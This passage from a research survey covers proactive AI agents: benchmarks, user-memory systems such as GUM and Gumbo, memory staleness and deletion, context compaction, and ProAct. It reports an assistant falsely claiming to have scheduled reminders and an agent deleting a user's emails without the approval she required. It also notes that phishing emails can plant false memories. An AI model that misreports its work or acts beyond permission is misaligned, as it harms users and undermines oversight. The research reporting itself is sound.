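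- **Recovery** comes after the user has said that the task is finished. One user has completed the paperwork for an event installation and will load the car tomorrow. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first.

The best pass rates were 72.9% for emergent needs and 75.4% for critical ones. On recovery, the best model, GPT-5.5, passed only 37.2% of the tests, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20%.

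Recovery is hard partly because the user's last message doesn't ask for anything, so a friendly goodbye seems sufficient. In the failures Harfi and colleagues examined, 44% of the replies were generic closings and 45% repeated work the model had already delivered. For 15 of the 16 models, the pass rate did not fall when the relevant detail came earlier in the conversation, so forgetting does not explain the failures.

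Standard benchmarks also predicted recovery poorly. The researchers compared scores on each type with scores on six well-known tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Across the 16 models, the average correlation with these tests was 0.80 for emergent needs, 0.86 for critical ones and 0.51 for recovery. With only 16 models, the 0.51 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.71). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came close to GPT-5.5 or beat it on several coding and mathematics tests, but passed only 7.4% of the recovery tests.

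Harfi and colleagues conclude that models fail at recovery because of their default behavior, not because they lack the ability. As evidence, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the grading criteria for each recovery test and had it answer again. People preferred the new replies to its ordinary ones in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. This is good evidence that people like such additions, but weaker evidence about the model's ability, because the criteria specified what kind of addition to make.

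The size of GPT-5.5's lead also depends on the judge. On a sample of 50 conversations, it led the next-best model in recovery by 25.5 points when the judge was GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI. The lead shrank to 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. Recovery was the hardest type for every model under all three judges.

### The arithmetic of rare needs

Needs are much rarer in ordinary life than in either benchmark. ProactBench grades replies only where the planner has placed a need, and in ProAgentBench the person needs help at half of the test moments.

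Suppose an agent considers offering help at 200 moments a day, and the person needs help at six of them. The agent recognises 90% of the needs and makes an unwanted offer at 5% of the other 194 moments. On average it makes 5.4 useful offers and 9.7 unwanted ones a day, so its precision is 36%. On a test where the person needed help at half of the moments, the same agent would have a precision of 95%.

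| Share of quiet moments with an unwanted offer | Unwanted offers per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38.8 | 12% |
| 5% | 9.7 | 36% |
| 1% | 1.9 | 74% |
| 0.3% | 0.6 | 90% |

To reach 90% precision without missing more of the times when a person wants help, the agent can make only about three unwanted offers in five days. At DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of 52%, it would make about 100 a day, although ordinary quiet moments should be easier to recognise than the ones in ProAgentBench.

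The result depends on how rare needs are. If a quarter of the 200 moments were needs, matching the share of AI use among the students' events, the agent with a 5% rate would have a precision of 86%. But somebody already typing a question into a chatbot has little use for an agent that offers to answer it. The needs that justify an anticipatory agent are the ones the person has not yet acted on, and these are probably much rarer.

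Whether 36% is good enough depends on what the agent does with its guess. With the values from the calendar example, 36% is enough for opening the calendar, where the threshold was 25%, but not for filling in an appointment, where the threshold was 75%.

Developers can also start by deciding how many false alarms people will tolerate. *PROVIA* (2026), a system that watches video from a wearable camera for mistakes in physical tasks, reports what share of mistakes it catches at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 false alarm per minute. Even the lowest rate would mean 48 false alarms in an eight-hour day. That rate may be acceptable to someone who turns the system on to cook one dish, but hardly for an assistant that is always running.

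Newer models still offer too much help. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 experts judged 8,000 responses that ten models gave to invented everyday situations. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.88% of its responses acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.75%. Across all ten models, 61.20% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far.

The two best models also held back most often, taking no action in 30% and 32% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B held back in only 0.4% of cases, and never when the person needed help, but only 55% of its responses were acceptable. Holding back helps only if the model does it at the right moments. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B held back in 21% of cases, yet only 41.5% of its responses were acceptable.

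### Needs that do not exist yet

All these tests assume that the user has a need the system could detect. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* objects that people often cannot say what they need because they have not yet discovered what matters. A system that extrapolates from past behaviour can offer only what that behaviour implies, and only from the possibilities the system already represents.

Suppose a couple starts looking at holidays with no destination in mind. They will need ferry tickets if they come to like the idea of visiting islands, but nothing about them yet determines whether they will. An agent with an incomplete picture may be very confident that they prefer trains to planes without knowing that the trip depends on whether they want to visit islands. Asking the couple what they need may not help, because they don't know either.

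The objection also affects how researchers score agents. ProAgentBench can count only needs that people recognised well enough to ask an AI model about. If an agent raised a useful question that nobody had thought of, the benchmark would probably count it as a false alarm.

One reply is that an agent can do some of the exploring itself. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies needs that an agent can identify only after it has found other information. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of boots for another size but has forgotten the order number. The agent has to use the customer's name and postcode to find the account, then the order, and then the right boots.

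They trained a small model to ask better search questions. From the same point in a task, they tried eight different questions, followed each to the end, and trained the model to prefer those that led to more of the necessary evidence. On a test that requires several searches in a row, the trained model found 89.5% of the evidence, while the untrained model found 78.3% with the same number of questions. The final answers improved much less. This only partly answers the objection, because the model had to find evidence for needs that the test's designers had fixed in advance.

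The better reply is that an agent can be useful without predicting a need the person hasn't formed yet, by offering something that helps them work out what they want. It could tell the couple that a ferry connects two places they have looked at, and let them decide what to do with that. The people who preferred ProactBench's additions had not asked for them either. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* itself recommends that agents raise overlooked questions and keep their actions reversible while their understanding is weak. *PROPER Agents* (2026), by two of the same researchers, tries to model unexpressed gaps in users' knowledge.

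This reply answers the objection only for suggestions. An agent still has no basis for booking the ferry before the couple wants to go. The reply also doesn't explain how to tell a good suggestion from a distracting one. Two people who rated questions for Levy and colleagues agreed in 88% of cases on whether a question reached an unstated need, but in only 68% on which of two questions was better.

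## General User Models: building a lasting memory of a person

A few minutes of screenshots often don't show the facts that determine whether a suggestion helps or distracts, such as a tight budget or a preference for planning trips alone. An agent needs persistent memory to use such facts. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds such a memory from whatever a person does on a computer.

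A General User Model, or GUM, is a growing list of short statements about one person, called propositions, each with a confidence score. While the first author was writing the GUM paper, their own GUM included the propositions that they were resolving comments from their advisor (confidence 0.7) and that they were struggling with the technical evaluation (0.5).

### One proposition, from observation to revision

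The system takes a screenshot whenever the person types or clicks. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then describes in writing what was on the screen and what the person did. The system can also take in text from other sources, such as notifications.

An audit step then decides whether to let the observation through. It applies contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the setting it came from. The language model draws on the existing propositions to answer a few set questions, including what kind of data this is, whom it concerns and who would receive it. If a professor's GUM contains many emails about teaching but no case of the professor sharing a password, the audit should block a screenshot of a bank login.

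In the paper's main example, the screenshots show the first author switching between a half-written paper and a video of an ice cream recipe. The language model first reasons in writing that the user appears distracted. It then writes the proposition "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", and gives it a confidence of 6 out of 10 and a decay score of 4.

Later the author sends ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and the system writes a second proposition about that. It then runs a keyword search for related propositions, favoring recent and varied ones, and the language model labels each result as identical, similar or unrelated. It labels the earlier recipe proposition as similar. The model then receives both propositions with their evidence and writes a replacement, "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10 and a decay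 score of 1.

The decay score controls fading. When the system searches, it multiplies a proposition's relevance by

γ = exp(−2αt),

where α is the decay score and t is the proposition's age in days. If the scores are divided by ten, as the confidence scores are, the original recipe proposition keeps 45% of its relevance after a day and 0.4% after a week. The revised one keeps 82% and 25%. The paper is inconsistent here, because elsewhere it gives "is a Ph.D. student" a decay factor of 1.0 to mark it as long-lasting. Under the formula, that proposition would lose 86% of its relevance overnight.

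Fading only lowers a proposition's rank in search results. Contradictory evidence can lower the system's confidence in it. If that confidence reaches zero, the system keeps the proposition but hides it from ordinary searches.

The author confirms that the ice cream proposition is true, but the revision raised its confidence from 6 to the maximum based on one more message, and changed "periodically views" to "regularly distracted". A similar revision could record two coincidences as a character trait.

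### How accurate the memory was

Eighteen people each gave a GUM their last 200 emails and then judged 30 propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. They rated 76% of the full system's propositions as accurate. A version that wrote propositions without retrieval or revision reached 74%, so those steps made little difference to accuracy. But people preferred the full system's propositions, which won 62% of their comparisons, while the simpler versions won 46% and 42% of theirs.

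The larger improvement was in calibration, which Shaikh and colleagues measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that revised without a proper search scored 0.36. However, giving every proposition a confidence of 76%, the overall accuracy, would have scored about 0.18, so the individual confidence scores were hardly better by this measure. Most of the error came from too little confidence, and every proposition rated 10 was correct, so rescaling the scores might help.

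The team then built an assistant called Gumbo on top of a GUM and gave it to five people for five days. It only watched their screens on the first day, then made suggestions on the other four. Participants rated 79% of a sample of its propositions as accurate, but the Brier score for its confidence in them was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% to every proposition. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as calibrated. An agent that acted only when these confidence scores passed a threshold would often stay silent when it was right.

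### What the assistant did with it

Gumbo drafts five possible suggestions whenever a new proposition appears. For each, the language model estimates the probability P that the user would value it, the benefit B, the cost C₁ of an unwanted suggestion and the cost C₂ of withholding a wanted one. Gumbo shows the suggestion when

P > C₁/(C₁ + B + C₂).

This is Horvitz's threshold, with the harm of failing to help when needed added to the benefit of helping. A language model now supplies the values, but the team did not check them against how much interruptions disrupted the participants. Too many suggestions still passed, because the rule is applied to each one separately, while the tenth suggestion in an hour is more annoying than the first. So the team limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute, which would still allow 480 in an eight-hour day.

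Participants gave 25% of the suggestions one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale. One participant was about to move across the country, and Gumbo worked backwards from the move-in date to make a schedule that accounted for the budget and the roommate. Another participant enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo offered a few ideas for the honeymoon instead of a full itinerary. Both suggestions relied on facts from well before Gumbo made them.

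About 21% of the suggestions were promising but poorly executed. In one case, Gumbo claimed it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, although it had no access to a reminder system. It also offered to do things that people were already finishing. Two of the five participants wanted to keep using it. All five knew the authors directly or through an acquaintance, so they may have been unusually patient.

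Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, tested more directly whether such a memory helps an agent decide when to offer help. Their desktop agent, Coco, stores GUM propositions and learns from how the user responds to its offers. On a benchmark with simulated users, removing the accumulated memory cut the best version's F1 from 0.48 to 0.39. With two other language models, F1 fell by less than 0.04.

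Ten people then used Coco for a week, and its average F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.52. This F1 is approximate because it counts a miss only when somebody asked for help while Coco was silent. The study also had no comparison group using a version that didn't learn, so some of the rise may come from people getting used to the agent. By the second day, one author's copy had learned to treat a visible "TODO" as a sign that help was welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the author was filling one in but not when they were scrolling past.

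### Asking now for what will matter later

Watching a screen reveals only what a person does there. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that users never mention. In its example, a person avoids crowded or loud events. The agent helps with several tasks without learning this, and later accepts an invitation to a crowded event while the person is offline. If the agent had asked about such events during an earlier, related task, it would have declined.

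The ATRBench benchmark has 20 synthetic people with a total of 284 hidden rules. Each rule has a test task that an agent is likely to get wrong if it doesn't know the rule. Before the tests, the agent helps each simulated user with about 28 everyday tasks, none of which requires the hidden rules. It may ask questions as it works. The user reveals a hidden rule if a question matches it, and deflects questions about rules that don't exist. The agent keeps the full transcripts, so a poor memory system can't explain a failure. During the tests the user is offline, and only the agent's first relevant decision counts.

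Wu and colleagues ran eight models under four conditions. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each model handled correctly.

| Model | No guidance | Told it may ask about lasting rules | Told to ask in every session | Given the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 91.0 |
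| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 93.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 93.0 |

The difference between the first and last columns, 62 to 77 points, measures what Wu and colleagues call the "proactivity gap". Its size is weak evidence of how often real assistants go wrong, because the team kept only test tasks that an uninformed agent usually failed. The more informative result is that the instructions to ask closed at most 15.5% of the gap.

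Most models asked almost nothing when told that they could ask questions. When told to ask in every session, seven of the eight did so, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden rule. Models usually applied a rule correctly once they had learned it, so the main difficulty was knowing what to ask. Some of the low match rate was unavoidable because, for 28% of the rules, no earlier task involved the relevant kind of action.

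Questions can be worth asking even if few of them reveal a rule, because one answer can be useful many times. Suppose, as in the calendar example, that the user loses 1 by answering a question and gains 10 from a correct decision. If 9% of questions reveal a rule, the expected gain from each question is 0.9 for every later occasion on which the rule applies, so a question is worth asking if the rule will apply at least twice. But the user would have to answer about eleven questions for each useful one. An agent that also watches the user could ask narrower questions. After seeing somebody decline two concerts, it could ask whether noise was the reason.

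### How memory goes wrong

A stored preference can go out of date without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they enjoy cycling to work, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but an agent planning next week's commute should take it into account. The benchmark has 400 such cases, each with three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one wrongly assumes it does, and one is an ordinary request whose answer depends on the change.

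The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as a new address, it scored 92% on direct questions, 71% on ordinary requests and 30% on those with a false assumption. When the change had to be worked out indirectly, as with the broken leg, the scores fell to 69%, 55% and 14%. When new evidence arrived, a memory system called LightMem marked only 3.3% of the outdated entries it had recalled as needing an update. Finding the new evidence wasn't the main problem, since LightMem retrieved it for 77.5% of the first two kinds of question.

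GUM's kind of fading wouldn't solve this, because a broken leg stops a person cycling at once, however recently they talked about it. Chao and colleagues tested a repair that checks each new fact against related old ones when it arrives, and marks them as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. It raised the score of the small model GPT-4o-mini from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the improvement on the first two kinds of question. On ordinary requests, the repaired model reached only 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any repair. Ordinary requests are the closest to what an anticipatory agent faces, since nobody prompts it to check whether the old fact still holds.

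Real people also change their minds. *DRACULA* (2026), a study of which steps users want a research agent to take, asked users to make the same choices again after five months. The agreement between each user's earlier and later choices ranged from an F1 of 0.43 to 0.95. One user first wanted a report to start with definitions because it was for an audience, then dropped them because the report was for their own use. A memory that recorded only "likes definitions" would have missed that the preference depended on who the report was for.

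The opposite error is to treat a one-off as a habit. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 sequences of users' interest in a category. In 77% of them, people kept returning to the category, which makes it fairly safe to remember. Sudden bursts of interest are harder to interpret, because a week of searching for prams could mean a new baby or a present for a friend. In the paper's test of expired short-term preferences, the best system, GPT-5.5 with a written memory, still used the outdated preference 25.7% of the time. An agent can also generalise too far when it writes a memory down, as in *MemFail*'s (2026) example of "sushi" stored as "Asian food". One Gumbo participant suggested that the system ask the user before relying on a doubtful inference, but Shaikh and colleagues did not test this.

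Errors also arise when several people share one memory. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines agents that store a password while serving Alice and retrieve it while serving Bob, and may then change Alice's account. In a simulated environment with 99 users, recording each credential's owner when the agent stored it was an effective fix. This works when the agent knows whom it is serving. But if a couple share a laptop and a login, screenshots don't reliably show who is typing, and a GUM will combine their habits as if they were one person.

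### When a summary drops an instruction

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session nears that limit, the software running the model has it summarise the session and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until she told it to. This approach had worked on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting her emails, and she described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026).

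Wang, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the failure in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). Their agent had the same instruction, and in 100 sessions it never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. In a larger test with other instructions, mostly using open models to summarise, only 17% of instructions survived compaction on average.

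Stronger models lose less when they summarize a conversation. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that summaries of real coding sessions kept 81% of the users' constraints. The summaries dropped only 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Requirements about what to build often survive in the agent's files too, while an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation. Losses also accumulate, because each summary builds on the last. In another test, with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth omitted about two.

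Wang and colleagues tested a fix in which a small model reads only the user's messages, copies any lasting instructions into a separate list and attaches the list to every summary. It kept more than 90% of the instructions, and models then followed them in 93% to 96% of tests. In the inbox experiment, however, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the team repeated the instruction after compaction. A harness that blocks deletion until the user approves, in line with Tang and colleagues' ledger of permissions, would protect the inbox even if the model lost the instruction or failed to follow it.

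### What the agent has to see

Gumbo's best suggestions required very private material. To plan one participant's move, it used the participant's budget, worries and conversations with a roommate, who had not agreed to take part.

The audit step caught only some privacy violations. In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 propositions as violating their privacy. At that rate, a memory of 1,000 propositions would contain about 39 violations. Some of the seven named the participant's friends. Others came from a phishing email, which the system mistook for evidence of the participant's interests. Anyone who can email a person may therefore be able to put false propositions into the system's memory of that person, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that attackers could do so deliberately. Consent also weakens with time, since two of the five Gumbo participants sometimes forgot that it was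 monitoring them.

Processing data on the user's own device removes one major risk, that of a company receiving a continuous record of the screen. Shaikh and colleagues recommend it, but in their studies they ran the models on servers they controlled and saved the propositions on participants' computers. Shao and colleagues ran the observing part of Coco locally, using a nine-billion-parameter model on one high-end consumer graphics card. Shao's team received only records of participants' ratings, dismissals and requests for help.

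Local processing doesn't fully protect the memory. Coco carries out tasks through a separate component that receives some of the memory and can search the rest, so what leaves the device depends on where that component runs. Local storage also doesn't protect the user from an employer or partner who controls the device. Even someone who can't open the memory may be able to learn some of what it contains. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to work out what an agent has retained by making requests and studying its choices.

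### What deletion leaves behind

Gumbo has a page where users can read, edit and delete propositions. They can correct the mistakes they notice, but deleting one entry may not remove the information. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) points out that the model, rather than the user, writes most of an agent's memory. In its experiments, a small model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets word for word into other memories. In the ice cream example, deleting the message to the colleague would leave the proposition about regular distraction, which is partly based on that message.

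In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) told an agent a secret code, let it write a summary, and then deleted the original message. One direct question recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, and never from agents that had not been told it. The summary repeated the message word for word, so this partly tests whether the model can read the remaining text. But when only separate pieces of the code remained, along with a rule for combining them, three models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

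Commands to forget can also fail. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that models sometimes claimed to have forgotten information they still had. And users may have to delete information from several places. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT handles deletion separately for saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps.

The most promising repair is to record which memories came from which, and to delete or rebuild everything that depends on the deleted item. When Saleh and colleagues did this, none of the secrets came back, but their records of origin were complete by design. GUM stores the observations behind each proposition, so it has some of the necessary records. The method can't catch clues with no recorded link to the secret. In *MemCut* (2026), readers could still work out 39% to 76% of secrets after the system had deleted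 the disclosure and ten further turns of conversation.

Thorough deletion can also destroy much of the memory. *Forget the Lineage* calculates that if each summary also draws on earlier summaries, forgetting 1% of a user's turns erases 74.8% of the memories derived from them. An agent can limit this by keeping summaries narrow, but it will then notice fewer connections between different parts of a person's life.

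Traces also remain in an agent that learns from feedback. Coco uses the person's reactions to rewrite its own instructions or adjust its model, and deleting a proposition doesn't reverse those changes. Shao and colleagues recommend that users be able to inspect and reset what the agent has learned as well as what it has stored, though a reset can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

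## ProAct: preparing work while the user is away

An agent that remembers a person can use idle time to start on their next request before they make it. The idea of using idle time is older than language models.

### Which problem to start on

Computers are often idle for long periods and then overloaded by a burst of work. A computer that can predict which problems are coming could solve some of them in advance. Horvitz called this idea continual computation. He set it out in *Thinking Ahead* (1999) and developed it in *Principles and applications of continual computation* (2001).

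To keep the next wait as short as possible, the computer should solve the most likely problem first, then the next most likely. One second of work on a problem with probability p shortens the expected wait by p seconds, whether the whole problem takes a minute or an hour. The computer therefore only needs to rank the problems by likelihood. If some delays do more harm than others, it should multiply each problem's probability by the harm per second of delay and rank them by the result. A problem with a 10% chance of arising then comes before one with a 60% chance if each second of delay on the first does ten times as much harm.

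The first part of a job is often worth more than the rest. Readers of a web page, for example, tend to get most of its value from the first screen of text. In such cases, the computer should keep switching to the piece of work with the highest expected value, which may mean fetching the text of several pages before the pictures on any of them.

Horvitz tried this with logs from MSNBC's news site. He used 95,000 moves between pages to estimate which page a reader would open next, and checked the estimates against 6,000 other moves. A browser would have had to fetch about 15 pages to have a 50% chance of already holding the next one, which works out to about 30 pages fetched for each one opened. Fetching that many made sense on an idle modem line, but not if every page cost money.

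### Thinking before the question arrives

A language model can prepare for a request without guessing it exactly, by working on material that several possible requests would need. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sleep-time Compute* by splitting maths problems in two. The model first received everything except the final question, and wrote down any inferences that might help. It then received the question, with its notes in place of the original text. In one problem, Yusuf has 10 square yards of grapes, with 87 grapes on every two-thirds of a square yard, and can harvest once a year. The model can work out that each harvest is 1,305 grapes before it learns that the question is how many he can harvest in two years.

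The team used school-level word problems and 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. After preparing, the models needed about a fifth as much computing at question time to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on AIME. Preparation also uses computing, so it was most worthwhile when many questions followed. With ten questions about the same text, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computing costs ten times as much while a user is waiting as it does in idle time.

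Preparation helped most when the question was predictable from the text, which Lin and colleagues measured by using another model to estimate how probable each question was. The grape question was the most predictable of its set. The least predictable was how much time two walkers had left after spending 48 minutes on coffee, which the earlier text hadn't mentioned. But the predictable questions were also much simpler, so difficulty may explain part of the pattern. When the models had plenty of computation available at question time, they sometimes did slightly better without the notes, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material.

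Sleep-time compute did worse with agents that wait for search results or for a program to finish. In *IdleSpec* (2026), it left the average accuracy of Gemma4-E4B almost unchanged (from 30.9% to 31.0%) and cut that of Qwen3.5-4B from 33.2% to 29.4%. *IdleSpec* attributes this to the difficulty of predicting what searches and programs will return. Its own method drafts some plans that assume the current step will succeed and others that assume it will fail, and the agent can ignore them all. This method raised the two models' accuracy to 35.5% and 40.0%, respectively.

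Preparing for a person's next reply also works best when the reply is predictable. In *Don't Wait to Reply*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had models reason about several possible replies while a simulated user was typing. This cut Qwen3.6-27B's response delay by 52% in a game of yes-or-no questions, 44% in interviews with patients, and 24% in conversations about vague requests, without reducing its accuracy.

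### How ProAct chooses what to prepare

ProAct applies these ideas to an assistant with persistent memory. After each exchange, it updates a profile of the user, a summary of past conversations and a store of facts. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to schedule a project review for ten the next morning.

ProAct then forecasts what the user may need next. Some forecasts, such as slides for the review, follow from the latest conversation. Others, such as an agenda, come from the user's habits. ProAct also makes forecasts from gaps in its memory, such as out-of-date definitions of the project's metrics. Each forecast includes a reason, a confidence score and a plan for the search. ProAct drops forecasts with a confidence below 0.6 and keeps at most three, plus any that come from gaps in its memory.

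A language model then rates each forecast from 0 to 100 on four scales, and ProAct searches immediately only if the average is at least 60.

| Possible need | Relevance | Missing knowledge | Added value | Timeliness | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review slides | 95 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 90 | Search now |
| Risk summary | 90 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 83 | Search now |
| Agenda | 70 | 35 | 40 | 70 | 54 | Leave for later |
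| Metric definitions | 55 | 70 | 45 | 50 | 55 | Store without searching |

The average leaves out the confidence score and the resources the search uses. A forecast with a confidence of 0.6 therefore ranks the same as one at 0.95 if their ratings are equal, whereas Horvitz's rule would put the more likely one first.

Before searching, ProAct checks whether its memory already covers the need. If its memory covers part of the need, ProAct searches only for the rest. If it covers little, ProAct breaks the need into smaller questions and searches for answers to each. It writes up the results as a short note with sources and saves it to memory.

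Finally, ProAct decides whether to tell the user. It scores each note by estimating its value, subtracting the estimated cost of interrupting, and adding 50. A note must score above 40 to be sent. If several do, ProAct sends only the best one and keeps the others for later. The slides have a value of 88 and a cost of 22, so ProAct sends them. But a note with a value of 45 and a cost of 50 would also pass, even though ProAct's estimates imply that the interruption would do more harm than good.

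### What the benchmark showed

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on ProActEval, a set of 200 invented scenarios covering 40 topics. GPT-4o simulated all the users, and GPT-4o-mini judged which of their needs the assistant had met. In one scenario, a 23-year-old with a first pay cheque asks how much their employer adds to their retirement savings, and will later want to know how to enrol. If the assistant has already explained enrolment, the simulated user skips that question.

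The team compared ProAct with a version that only answers questions and one that searches in idle time without predicting what the user will need. The last row shows the number of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

| Average per conversation | Answers only | Searches without forecasts | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns needed to meet all essential needs | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
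| Questions the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Share of all needs met | 89.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% |
| Share of claims without support | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Predictable needs met before the user asked | 0% | 0% | 42.8% |
| Extra tokens | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

Searching without forecasts achieved almost nothing, so the forecasts were essential. They also required about 105,000 extra tokens for every question ProAct spared the user.

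A much simpler assistant achieved about two thirds of ProAct's saving, with users asking 8.43 questions on average. Hu and colleagues built it by giving GPT-4o instructions adapted from Lu and colleagues' earlier proactive agent, and it did no work between turns. It met only 32 of 1,572 predictable needs early, while ProAct met 703, but it had the advantage of receiving a sheet with all the relevant facts at every turn. Searching in advance could save more time in real use, where an assistant has to find the facts first, but real needs are probably also harder to forecast than ones that a benchmark has arranged in order.

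In the pay-cheque scenario, ProAct finished in six turns and the version that only answers took nine. Part of that difference was luck, because ProAct doesn't forecast in the first turn, but its ordinary answer happened to cover enrolment and one other later question. Over 200 scenarios, where luck matters less, ProAct saved an average of 1.20 turns (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.45).

Correct forecasts often didn't help. ProAct met at least one need early in 192 scenarios, but in 82 of these the user asked no fewer questions. Sometimes the information came too late, or the user would have got it in the same turn anyway. In a scenario about museum conservation, the version that only answers questions met all 14 needs and ProAct met seven. Hu and colleagues think such failures occur when prepared material crowds out the answer to the user's question. On a smaller set of scenarios, raising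 the search limit from 4 to 16 increased the share of needs met early from 25% to 43%, but the number of questions users asked didn't fall steadily.

ProAct's memory scored 84.3% on MemBench, a separate test of how well systems infer preferences and emotions from long histories. This was ten points above the best earlier system, but the lead fell to three points when the histories were ten times as long.

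### When preparation is worth it

The expected value of preparing something is

pS − C − R,

where p is the chance that the user uses it, S is the time it then saves, C is the computing cost and R is the time spent reviewing it. Suppose a briefing would save 20 minutes and takes 3 minutes to check, and the computing costs as much as half a minute of the user's time. If the agent shows the briefing as soon as it is ready, the user spends the 3 minutes whether or not the briefing is useful. With p at 20%, the expected value is 4 − 0.5 − 3, or half a minute. If the agent hides the briefing until the user asks for one, the user reviews it only when they want it. The value is then 0.2 × (20 − 3) − 0.5, or 2.9 minutes.

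A p of 20% is realistic for some kinds of work. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians received drafts they hadn't asked for and used 20% of them on average. The rate ranged from 11% for primary care nurses to 44% for the clinical pharmacists who worked with them. Time spent reviewing drafts can also cancel out the time saved writing. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at one hospital used the draft for 58% of messages and wrote faster when they did, but they spent longer reading before they acted, so the total time was about the same. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found inconsistent time savings in live trials, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

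An agent can also prepare for several possible requests. Suppose the user will want at most one of the four documents below, and each takes and saves as much time as the briefing. The last two columns give the expected value, in minutes, of preparing each one.

| Document | Chance the user wants it | Hidden until the user asks | Shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 40% | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Risk summary | 20% | 2.9 | 0.5 |
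| Budget comparison | 10% | 1.2 | −1.5 |
| Project history | 2% | −0.2 | −3.1 |

The agent should prepare the first three documents if it keeps its work hidden, but only the first two if it shows everything at once, because the user then has to review each one. The break-even probability, given by Horvitz's threshold L/(L + B), is 2.9% for hidden work (a loss of 0.5 minutes against a gain of 16.5) and 17.5% for work shown at once (a loss of 3.5 minutes against the same gain). Both are far below the 75% that an agent needed before filling in a calendar appointment. The best model in ProAgentBench identified the right type of help only 37% of the time, which would be good enough here.

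Preparing several guesses stops being worthwhile when computing is expensive or there are too many possibilities. If each document took 3 minutes' worth of computing, even a hidden budget comparison would lose 1.3 minutes. If the user were equally likely to want any of 100 documents, none would be worth preparing even with the original amount of computing. Hidden work also helps only people who ask, a drawback the table leaves out. Someone who has forgotten about the review won't benefit from slides they don't know exist.

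When there are many possible requests, the agent may do better to prepare what they have in common. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) gives an invented example in which a computer must answer a question about a text within half a second of receiving it. Indexing the whole text in advance and then answering takes 3.25 seconds of computing and always meets the deadline. Guessing the question takes 1.75 seconds if the guess is right and 2.75 if it is wrong, and a wrong guess makes the answer a second late. With a 60% chance of guessing right, guessing needs about a third less computing on average but meets the deadline only 60% of the time. Guessing is the better choice only if the computer doesn't have enough computing time to build the index. For the project review, the agent could collect the latest figures and open risks, which would be useful whether the user asks for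 slides, an email or an agenda.

### When a wrong guess is not cheap

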